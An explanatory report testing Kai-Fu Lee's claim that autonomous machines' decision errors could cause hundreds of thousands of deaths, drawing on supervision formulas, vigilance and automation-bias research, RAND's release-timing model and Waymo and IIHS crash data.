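# Deaths from the decision errors of autonomous machines, and whether human supervision would prevent them

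## The claim of hundreds of thousands of deaths, and the terms needed to test it

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving that action first. Examples include driverless taxis, insulin pumps that adjust doses automatically, and airliner flight-control software that moves the tail without a command from the pilots. These machines sometimes choose wrongly, and people have died as a result. It is hard to estimate how many more people will die as the machines spread, and how many of those deaths a human supervisor would prevent, partly because supervisors make mistakes too.

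### Lee's article

In May 2022 Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who now runs a venture capital firm, wrote a column for the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, *AI’s trolley problem can lead us to surprising conclusions*. Lee writes that cars, industrial robots and medical robots will become more capable and more independent over the next 20 years, and that their decision-making errors could eventually cause "hundreds of thousands of deaths". He says these deaths would be avoidable with humans "in the loop". He also says the technology would save more lives than it takes, provided that society adopts it responsibly.

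The trolley problem in the title is a thought experiment in which an onlooker can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Lee uses it to explain why many people object to machines making life-and-death decisions. He in effect favors diverting the trolley, and treats the deaths as "short-term pain" on the way to a larger gain. He sees a case for launching robots once they do slightly better than people, beginning with tools that assist a human and with confined settings, and he expects cars eventually to have no steering wheel. His remark about humans in the loop is therefore not an argument for keeping them there.

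Lee gives no calculation for the toll. He provides no number of machines, error rate or source, and doesn't say whether the deaths would fall in one year or over decades, in one country or worldwide. He does give figures for the benefits of self-driving cars, saying they could prevent 47,000 serious accidents and 3,900 deaths in the United Kingdom over a decade. He also cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that such cars would save lives even if they were only 10% safer than human drivers. Neither figure concerns supervision or helps to derive the toll.

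The Chinese and English versions of the claim give different numbers of deaths. Lee (2022) posted an authorised Chinese version on his blog at the news outlet Caixin, which puts the number at 数百上千人, meaning some hundreds of people, perhaps a thousand or so. The English text, reprinted below it, gives hundreds of thousands. The Chinese otherwise follows the English fairly closely. A translator's mistake could explain the difference, and so could a deliberate softening. The World Economic Forum published the English figure, which is the one worth testing.

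Lee's firm had invested in one of the companies he praises. He is chairman and chief executive of Sinovation Ventures, and he earlier headed Google's business in China and was a vice-president at Microsoft and Apple. One of his examples is WeRide, a Chinese self-driving company whose buses and street cleaners he describes as substantially safer than human operators. A WeRide brochure with figures up to September 2019 listed Sinovation among the investors in an early round of $57 million and Lee as a business advisor. Ding (2021), in *WeRide Receives $310 Million as Beijing Opens Highways to Autonomous Car Tests*, reported that Sinovation had also joined the later round. In a 2023 draft prospectus, WeRide disclosed that in February 2020 it had given a Sinovation fund in Guangzhou a warrant, or right to buy shares, with a total exercise price of 30 million yuan.

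Lee mentions none of this in the article. It calls for some caution about his praise of WeRide and his confidence in the net saving, but it gives little reason to suspect him of inflating the death toll, since an investor in self-driving cars gains nothing by frightening people about them.

### What counts as an error, and what counts as supervision

A decision error is a harmful choice by a machine whose hardware can still carry out commands. For example, a car's brakes may work, but its software never applies them because it has misclassified a pedestrian. If the software commanded the brakes and they failed, the failure would be mechanical. Lee's own example, the Uber test car that killed a woman near Phoenix in 2018, is a decision error.

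Choices that a machine makes on false sensor data also count as decision errors here. The motors still respond to commands, and a person with another source of evidence, such as a second instrument or a window, could see that the action is wrong and stop it, so Lee's claim about supervision applies to these cases as much as to any other. There is also a case for classing them as mechanical failures, since a part has broken.

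Engineers use "in the loop" more narrowly than other people do. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) reserves the phrase for systems in which a person influences every decision cycle. A doctor who must approve a computer's reading of a scan before anyone acts on it is in the loop in this sense. A human "on the loop" watches the machine act by itself and can step in, like a driver in a car that steers itself.

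On the strict reading, Lee's claim nearly contradicts itself, because a machine that waits for approval of each action is no longer autonomous. Its autonomous errors disappear by definition, and the question becomes how often people approve bad proposals. The strict reading is also impractical for a car in traffic, because nobody can approve each steering movement at 100 kilometres an hour. Most of the machines Lee has in mind could only have a human on the loop, so a fair test of his claim has to include that arrangement.

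In either arrangement, having a person present does not guarantee effective supervision. Methnani and colleagues note that a supervisor may lack the information needed to influence the process rationally, or may control only some parts of the system. Supervisors rarely intervene when they trust a machine too much and intervene too often when they distrust it. Excessive intervention can itself be dangerous.

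The deaths also need a baseline. Gross deaths are all the deaths that the machine's errors cause. Net deaths are the deaths with the machine in use minus the deaths if people had done the same work, so a negative number means that the machine saves lives. To take invented figures, if human operators would kill a million people over some period and machines doing all the same work alone would kill 300,000, gross deaths are 300,000 and net deaths are minus 700,000. In this example, Lee's "hundreds of thousands" is true, and so is his claim that the technology saves more lives than it takes.

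The part of Lee's sentence about supervision can also be true in this example. Supervisors who are worse at the work than the machine on average can still prevent its errors, provided they are right in the cases where it is wrong. Lee observes that robots and people make different kinds of mistake. A robot with very fast reflexes can misidentify an object that any passer-by would recognise. If supervisors caught two thirds of the fatal errors and did no harm of their own, the 300,000 deaths would fall to 100,000.

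### Two formulas

Deaths without supervision are the product of three quantities:

D = N × e × f

Here N is exposure, the amount of activity in which an error can occur, such as miles driven, flights or scans read. The rate e is the number of errors per unit of exposure, and f is the share of those errors that kill if nobody corrects them. (The formula counts one death per fatal error. For an airliner, where one error can kill everyone on board, f has to stand for the average number of deaths per error and can exceed one.)

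With a supervisor the total becomes

S = N × e × f × (1 − c) + N × h

where c is the catch rate, the share of harmful errors that the supervisor corrects in time, and h is the number of deaths per unit of exposure that supervision itself causes. Harmful overrides, in which the supervisor turns a correct machine action into a harmful one, belong in h. So do deaths from delay, where a machine has to wait for a person's approval. What counts for c is the catch rate among errors that would have killed. A supervisor may do well on slow, obvious errors and badly on sudden ones, and if the sudden ones are the deadly ones, his overall record will flatter him.

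To catch an error, a supervisor has to notice it, choose the right response and act in time. The catch rate is the product of the probabilities of success at each step, given success at the steps before it. A supervisor who notices 90% of errors, chooses correctly for 90% of those, and then acts in time for 80% of the rest has a catch rate of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. Of 1,000 errors that would be fatal without supervision, about 350 would still be fatal, and any harmful overrides would add to the deaths. To prevent nine tenths of the deaths, the supervisor would need to succeed about 96.5% of the time at each step. As worded, Lee's claim that people could avoid the deaths altogether requires a catch rate of one and an h of zero.

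Supervision saves lives when S is smaller than D. Subtracting one from the other gives

D − S = N × (c × e × f − h)

which is positive only if c × e × f > h. The exposure N has dropped out of the condition. The spread of a technology decides how many lives supervision saves or costs, but has no bearing on which of the two it does.

The effect of supervision still depends on the error rate e, so a supervisor who saves lives at first can add deaths once the software improves. Suppose a machine drives 100 billion miles, errs once in 10 million miles, and one error in ten is fatal. Without supervision, 1,000 people die. Suppose the supervisor described above is added, and his overrides kill one person per 500 million miles. About 350 people die from errors he misses and 200 from his overrides, so supervision saves about 450 lives. If the software becomes ten times as good, it kills 100 people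 without supervision. With the same supervisor, 35 die from missed errors and 200 from overrides, so supervision adds about 135 deaths. The break-even point is when the software is a little more than three times as good as it was at the start.

The figures are invented, and holding h fixed may be unfair, because a driver who comes to trust the car will probably grab the wheel less often, which would lower h as well. But c is likely to fall with it, for reasons psychologists have been studying since the Second World War.

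### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. Vigilance declines with time on the task. Research on that decline goes back to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. He published his first results in 1948.

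In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a test that Mackworth built. A pointer moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second, and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Participants' only task was to report the skips. Those who watched for two hours missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance did not recover during the session. A half-hour break restored it fully. A telephone message after an hour, urging them to try harder, also sharply improved it, but telling them beforehand to expect more skips at a certain stage made no difference.

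Psychologists agree that people miss more signals as a watch goes on, but they still dispute why. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to 1963, when one team concluded that watchers become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal and another that they become worse at telling signals from background. A third possibility is that watchers stop paying attention for a while. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, since a warning tone might regain the attention of a driver whose mind has wandered but do little for one who sees the hazard and hesitates.

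Mackworth's participants had only to detect one simple signal and had nothing to take control of. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the problem in automated plants and cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates this as a solution that increases the problem. One irony is that designers automate work because people are unreliable, then leave people to do whatever could not be automated, including checking the automation.

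Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes problems with all three steps of the catch rate. Citing Mackworth, she judges it "humanly impossible" to watch for unlikely abnormalities for much more than half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. Choosing correctly depends on a feel for the current state of the process. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone who must suddenly take over doesn't have that time. Acting requires physical skill, which fades without use, and the operator has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and calls for more skill than usual.

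Bainbridge is firmest about failures that develop within a few seconds. She holds that only a reliable automatic response will do, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. In the formula, the chance of acting in time is then close to zero, and skill at noticing or choosing cannot make up for it. She argues from earlier studies and industrial practice, without an experiment of her own, and she does not reject supervision altogether. She recommends alarms, simulator practice and a period of manual control in each shift, and she remarks that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training.

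Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It is a different weakness from the boredom and lack of practice of Bainbridge's operator. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, follows a definition by Mosier and colleagues and divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction.

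*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of mistakes in prescriptions. Correct warnings cut the participants' errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn of a mistake, participants missed 28.7% more mistakes than a control group who worked without software. The control group had no software to rely on, so they looked harder. Nobody can therefore estimate a supervisor's catch rate from how well the same person does the job alone.

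Human supervision seems to work less well when the machine is more reliable. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Klein and Feltmate describe a laboratory experiment on vigilance in which a row of six disks appeared every two seconds and participants had to report any row with one disk slightly larger than the rest. These rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total, and participants reported a smaller proportion of them when they were rarer. Applying this result to self-driving cars takes some extrapolation, because even 2% is far above the error rate a regulator would allow in a machine on the road.

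If it does apply, c falls as e falls, so the benefit of supervision shrinks faster than the error rate. If the software makes a tenth as many errors and the supervisor's catch rate halves, c × e × f falls to a twentieth of its former value. That smaller benefit then has to be weighed against whatever remains of h.

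## RAND's projection of road deaths under early and late release

Lee's remark that self-driving cars would save lives even if they were only 10% safer than people appears to come from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. The report compares US road deaths under two policies. One lets companies sell automated cars to the public once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other makes them wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lower the long-run death toll in any of the conditions Kalra and Groves explored, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

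RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article summarising the report, quotes Mark Rosekind, then head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), who had asked in 2016 how many lives the country might lose while it waited for perfect cars. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, warned that NHTSA's own proposed policy might raise total deaths by slowing the technology down. Kalra and Groves estimated the effect of delay on road deaths. Their headline figures are net lives saved, but gross deaths, which Lee left unexplained, can be calculated from them.

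### How the model works

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists the inputs a user must supply. The calculation starts from a future without automated cars, in which annual deaths equal the miles Americans drive multiplied by the deaths per mile in ordinary cars. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. Growth in travel raises the projected number of deaths, and improvements in ordinary cars lower it.

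The user then chooses when automated cars go on sale, how much of all driving they eventually take over, and how long that takes. Two more inputs set how safe the cars are at release and how fast they improve. If new software reaches cars already on the road, the whole fleet improves at once; otherwise, a car from the first year stays as dangerous as it was when sold until its owner scraps it.

Automated cars may also change how much people travel. If people drove 15% more because they could work or sleep on the way, total deaths would rise slightly even if the cars were 10% safer per mile, since 0.9 × 1.15 is about 1.04.

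In simplified form, the lives saved in one year are

M₀ × r − M₁ × [(1 − p) × r + p × a]

where M₀ and M₁ are the miles driven without and with automated cars, r is deaths per mile in ordinary cars, a is deaths per mile in automated cars, and p is the automated share of all miles. If total travel stays the same, this reduces to M × p × (r − a). Deaths in crashes of automated cars are M × p × a.

Kalra and Groves don't claim to know the values of these inputs, and state that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool that lets readers try their own assumptions, calls the forces involved "deeply uncertain". The researchers ran 500 scenarios and checked which policy saved more lives in each, rather than make a single forecast, which would have needed a best guess for every input.

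RAND projected fewer road deaths under early release than under late release in most scenarios in the near term and in all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports a difference of thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

Agreement among 500 scenarios is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a single favorable input. It doesn't make the result 100% likely, because nobody assigned probabilities to the scenarios, and both policies assume that the cars are actually safer than human drivers on the day of release.

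### The two published scenarios

In one scenario, consumers can buy automated cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles by 2060. They save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other scenario, regulators delay the cars' release until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. More people want one immediately, so the cars take 30 years to reach 80% of miles instead of 40. They save an estimated 580,000 lives by 2070.

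Simple arithmetic comes close to both totals if we assume that the automated share of travel grows linearly, that safety improves linearly until 2035 and then stays at 90%, and that 53,000 people a year would otherwise die on the roads. The 53,000 is an average fitted to RAND's totals. It is well above the 2016 figure because travel and deaths both grow in the scenario. The third row of the table shows what would happen if the cars went on sale in 2020 and never improved.

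| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070, as published | Lives saved, reconstructed | Deaths in crashes of automated cars, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, 90% by 2035 | 1.1 million | 1.11 million | 160,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 580,000 | 570,000 | 64,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, no improvement | none published | 130,000 | 1.14 million |

The gap between the published scenarios comes almost entirely from the head start. Automated cars drive the equivalent of 24 years of all US travel by 2070 with early release, but only 12 with late release. The mediocre quality of the first cars hardly matters, because they drive less than a tenth of the early-release total before 2035. Most of the gap opens after 2040, when the early cars do 40% of the driving and the late ones are just going on sale.

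The result depends much more on the assumption that the cars improve. If they stayed 10% safer than human drivers, early release would save far fewer lives than waiting for safer cars. To match late release, the early cars would have to average about 45% safer than human drivers over all the miles they drive.

The last column of the table is this model's closest equivalent to Lee's toll. If the cars are never more than 90% safer than the drivers they replace, at least one person dies in their crashes for every nine lives they save. A saving of 1.1 million lives therefore implies at least 120,000 such deaths, however quickly people adopt the cars. The straight-line version gives 160,000 because the cars are less safe in the early years. Early release leads to about two and a half times as many deaths in crashes of automated cars as late release, but half a million fewer road deaths overall.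 Someone who counted only the deaths in crashes of automated cars would wrongly conclude that late release was the better policy.

Not all of the 160,000 would die from a machine's decision errors, since other people also drive into automated cars. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined 159 crashes of automated cars that seemed serious enough to report to the police, and judged the automated car the likely main contributor in 14% of them. That share of the 160,000 deaths would be about 22,000. But the 14% comes from crashes of all severities on roads full of human drivers, and it would presumably rise as those drivers became rarer.

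### Whether more driving makes the cars safer

Kalra and Groves expect the cars to improve through use, because their machine-learning software improves largely as the cars encounter new roads, weather and situations. They therefore expect a large fleet to improve faster than the small test fleets of 2017. Templeton (2020), in *IIHS is wrong in claim*, makes the same argument by comparison with teenagers, who are allowed to drive because practice is the main way they become safer adult drivers. He doubts that people would accept this reasoning for machines, because the early victims would not weigh their own harm against the total benefit to others.

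This argument also implies a drawback of supervision that the formula in the previous section omits. According to RAND's article, the test fleets of 2017 had trained safety drivers and were not accumulating miles quickly. If cars learn mainly from miles driven, requiring a person in every car slows their learning and leads to more deaths later. The model has no term for a supervisor, so it does not estimate how many of the remaining deaths one would prevent.

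The record of Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, is a partial test of whether autonomous cars become safer as they drive more. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and about 39 million in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. Over 2021–2024 they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Earlier studies had put the advantage at 64% for Google's cars and 55% for Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues interpret this as a company "maintaining a level of safety" while it expands. The figures show no steep improvement with mileage, though the studies' different methods and Waymo's move into new areas could hide some learning.

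They also suggest that a car can become much safer than human drivers without mass sales. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in the period, while people drove 222 billion in the same places. *The Enemy of Good* concedes that waiting might cause few extra deaths if safety improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but dismisses this as implausible. It now looks more plausible. On the straight-line assumptions above, delaying release by up to about six years would cause no extra deaths by 2070 if the cars were 90% safer when released and then spread over 30 years.

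Waymo's record is weaker evidence about deaths than about crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in its 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one fatal crash over that distance.

The rarity of road deaths also makes a 10% threshold hard to enforce. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, which would have taken existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a car would have to drive 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it is safer than a human driver. A regulator who approved a car in 2020 as 10% safer than the average driver would have been relying on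 simulations, minor crashes and judgement, and the car could have been more dangerous than that driver.

MITRE's *Transportation safety of highly automated vehicles from design to deployment* (2021) argues that keeping a person at the wheel as a precaution until the evidence comes in may not be feasible. Drivers have the same trouble taking over suddenly as Bainbridge's plant operators, and they have no formal training with the automated system, so cars that depend on them might be more dangerous than fully automated ones.

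### Which crashes automation would prevent

The 90% figure also needs support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tried to estimate what share of crashes automation would prevent. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) used case files from a national survey of crashes in 2005–2007. The sample was 5,471 crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that police recorded, that emergency medical services attended, and that left at least one vehicle needing a tow (Mueller, 2022, *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*).

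The researchers sorted the ways drivers contributed to crashes into five groups: failing to perceive a hazard, mispredicting what others would do, deciding badly, handling the car badly, and being incapacitated by drink, illness or sleep. They imagined that every car was automated, saw better than people and could not be incapacitated. That would prevent the 23% of crashes that involved only perception errors and the 10% that involved incapacitation, but the other 67% could remain. Bad decisions contributed to 41% of all crashes, handling errors to 23% and mispredictions to 17%, with some crashes in more than one group. Speeding was a factor in 23% of crashes.

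IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) says that automation might prevent only a third of crashes if the cars "drive too much like people", but headlines tended to omit that condition. It cites the Uber crash in Arizona as an example of a problem that better perception would not solve, because the car eventually identified the pedestrian but failed to predict that she would cross its path.

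Developers objected that they were designing their cars to avoid the other errors too. In reply, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, an industry coalition, put the avoidable share at about 72% and called any such estimate "fundamentally speculative", according to Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Car Makers at Odds With Insurance Industry Study* (2020). In Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study*, the coalition compares the Institute's reasoning to saying that a marble won't roll far if it isn't round.

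The evidence so far favors the coalition, at least for one company. Waymo's 68% reduction is about twice what the Institute expected from perception and sobriety alone, although Waymo achieved it on city streets rather than a national sample of roads. The Institute's point about speeding still matters for RAND's scenarios, in which consumers buy the cars. A manufacturer competing for impatient buyers might let its cars break the speed limit, whereas a taxi company has little reason to.

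Early release would look much less attractive if the Institute's one-third were right for such cars and applied to deaths as well as crashes. If safety rose from 10% to 33% by 2035 and stopped there, then on the same straight-line assumptions the cars would save about 410,000 lives by 2070 instead of 1.1 million, and about 860,000 people would die in their crashes. How good the cars eventually become therefore affects gross deaths much more than net savings.

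### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

Promoters of automation often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from the same survey that the Institute used. Investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason", which Mueller defines as the immediate reason for the final event in the causal chain. In 94% of crashes, that reason was a driver's error. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission reports the figure in these terms, but others omit the qualification. RAND's article says human error causes more than 90% of crashes, and a speaker at a 2016 U.S. Senate hearing cited the 94% and called these crashes "preventable".

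Choosing a single reason for a crash leaves out other causes, as one of Mueller's cases shows. A woman was driving a 1993 Toyota Camry downhill round a bend in the rain when it hit standing water, spun across the road and struck a utility pole. She was going too fast for the conditions, and the rear tyres had no tread. Investigators coded the tyres as the critical reason, so the crash falls outside the 94%, although a slower driver might have stayed on the road. In other cases a driver's mistake is the critical reason and a bad road or a worn part only contributes. An automated car might avoid some crashes of either kind but not others.

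Axios' *Why driverless cars could save far fewer lives than expected* adds that the government study behind the number dates from 2008 and was never meant to assess automated cars. A task force of the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance statisticians, found that 49% of crashes involved at least one factor that could disable the technology or make it less effective. Philip Koopman, an automated-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that the cars would prevent about 10,000 deaths a year, roughly a quarter of the total, compared with an average of 22,000 a year in RAND's 50-year early-release scenario.

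The 94% figure also excludes crashes that only a machine would cause. Harvey Rosenfield of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, warns of "new and unprecedented risks" while automated and ordinary cars share the road. The RAND model can account for such crashes because its safety input covers all deaths per mile, whatever their cause. The model does not use the 94% figure, but quoting the figure alongside the results makes a 90% improvement seem better founded than it is.

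### The risk of a backlash, and what happened after 2020

Kalra said the right threshold for release was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She warned in RAND's article that a backlash against one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. None of the model's listed inputs makes the spread of the cars depend on public reaction to their crashes, so a user can represent a backlash only by entering a slower spread by hand.

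Even if total road deaths fell, a change in who dies could provoke a public backlash, for example if fewer people died in cars but more died on bicycles. This change would count as a gain in the RAND model, which weights all deaths equally. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that a net reduction in deaths may be unethical when it makes one group safer by endangering another.

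Kalra's warning has partly come true, though the industry as a whole carried on. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible. Uber's test car killed the pedestrian in 2018, and a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

Kalra also had a family connection to the industry, which RAND disclosed. While she was working on the report, her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and he had previously been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND states that neither he nor the companies influenced the report, that it funded the work from its supporters' gifts and its own operating income, and that the report was peer reviewed. The conclusion favours companies like Nuro,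 but the arithmetic is correct whoever did it, so a sceptic would do better to examine the inputs, especially the 90%.

The timing in RAND's early-release scenario was certainly too optimistic. In 2020 no American could buy the car it described, and Waymo was opening a taxi service in Phoenix. If automated cars' share of US travel had risen in a straight line from zero in 2020 to 80% in 2060, it would have reached 8% by 2024. Waymo's driverless miles over 2021–2024 equaled about 0.02% of human driving in the areas where it operated. If sales began in 2030 and everything else followed the early-release scenario, the number of lives saved by 2070 would fall from 1.1 million to about 730,000.

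### Projections from measured crash rates

Researchers can now use measured figures for the cars' safety instead of assumed ones. In a research letter in *JAMA Surgery*, Armaan Malhotra, a neurosurgery resident at the University of Toronto, and colleagues forecast American road injuries from NHTSA data for 2009–2023. They applied two possible reductions, the 80% that Waymo reports for its own cars and a more cautious 50%. Howe interviews Malhotra about the method in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*

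The number of injuries avoided depends heavily on adoption. Byford reports in *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries* that Americans would avoid about 67,000 injuries over the decade if automated cars accounted for 1% of distance travelled and halved the risk. They would avoid more than a million if the cars reached 10% of distance by 2035 and cut the risk by 80%. The forecast of injuries without the cars is so uncertain that even the larger reduction falls within its margin of error. The study also counts injuries of all severities, so it is not a direct check on RAND's count of deaths.

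In Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Saving Lives, Doctor Calls It 'A Public Health Breakthrough'*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin extrapolates further, using Waymo's figures up to July 2025. He argues that the country may be on the way to eliminating traffic deaths as a leading cause of mortality, if those results are representative of automated cars in general. That is a large assumption. Malhotra points out that much of his own data came from cars in big cities and that researchers will have to extrapolate to highways and rural areas. Axios reports that about 51% of US crash deaths occur on rural roads, and expects neither the economics nor the technology to bring automated cars there soon.

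## Waymo's record without a driver in the car

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, and it is the only operator of such cars that publishes detailed mileage figures. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles, driven with no human driver in the car, through June 2026 in the five urban areas it analyses. Its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. Waymo (2026) announced these figures, its most recent, on 24 September. The previous release, Waymo (2026), covered 220 million miles through March and gave almost identical percentages.

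| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 |

The last column follows from the percentages and Waymo's estimates of how many crashes its cars avoided. The 95% reduction is based on three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, which puts the true reduction between about 85% and 99%, if the estimate for human drivers is right.

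### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo takes its crash data from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 from companies operating automated cars. At first, companies had to report any contact that caused even slight property damage. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed this from 16 June 2025. According to Waymo's (2025) release notes, a crash without injuries now generally has to be reported only if it does more than $1,000 of damage, but there is no minimum if the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something. Human drivers face no such mixed rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its minor-damage crashes with theirs. Companies must still report every crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag.

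The human figures come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. It then adjusts for where in each county its cars drive, because crashes are more common in dense districts. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, so their average is four. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark would be 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8.

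Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. This probably makes its cars look worse in comparison with human drivers. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's driverless crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

Both sides of the comparison count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. An automated car that drives 100 miles and then hits a car from outside its fleet has the same record as either driver, but its crash rate would look twice as high if compared with one crash in 200 miles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

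The last step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to include them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, for which it has no good estimate of how many crashes go unreported.

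### What independent researchers dispute

Waymo's figures and those of the IIHS differ most in San Francisco. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. They counted crashes of all severities, and Waymo says California's police records omit many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. The IIHS data show about 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, though that figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

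Much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of area. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles across the whole urban area, which includes Oakland. Waymo's benchmark, weighted towards the streets its cars use, is 6.71, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's area is the better match, since its cars drove almost entirely within the city during the years IIHS studied. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. But even without that correction, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high as theirs, so outside researchers ought to check the adjustment for location.

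The IIHS method avoids estimating how many crashes people conceal, but it is subjective. The researchers judged from the description of each crash whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, and companies had redacted some of the descriptions.

The Waymo was also empty in 31 of 64 police-reportable crashes, according to Teoh and colleagues. Nobody was injured in 25 of those 31, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo had passengers. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be injured. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy even in an empty car. The reductions in airbag deployments and injuries are equal, which suggests that empty seats don't explain much of the result.

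People also disagree about which drivers to compare the cars with. The average human driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and often drives an old car. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles, and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars of model years 2018–2021. The reduction was 92% against human-driven cars of all ages, so vehicle age makes little difference. Waymo says the data don't exist for a similar comparison with sober drivers or with taxi drivers across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used crash data from human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator.

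Waymo counts a serious-injury crash only if both the federal report and the police report list the injury as serious or fatal, a requirement that doesn't apply to the human count. It requests the police report only if the federal report lists such an injury. Waymo's count therefore misses a serious crash if the federal report understates the injury or if Waymo cannot get the police report. Teoh and colleagues found two crashes labelled serious in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, and seven more in which the severity was unknown but not fatal. Waymo counts only three serious crashes in 271 million miles, and two of those are probably fatal crashes from 2025, so it probably counted at most one of the two earlier crashes. If the true number were nine instead of three, the reduction would still be about 84%.

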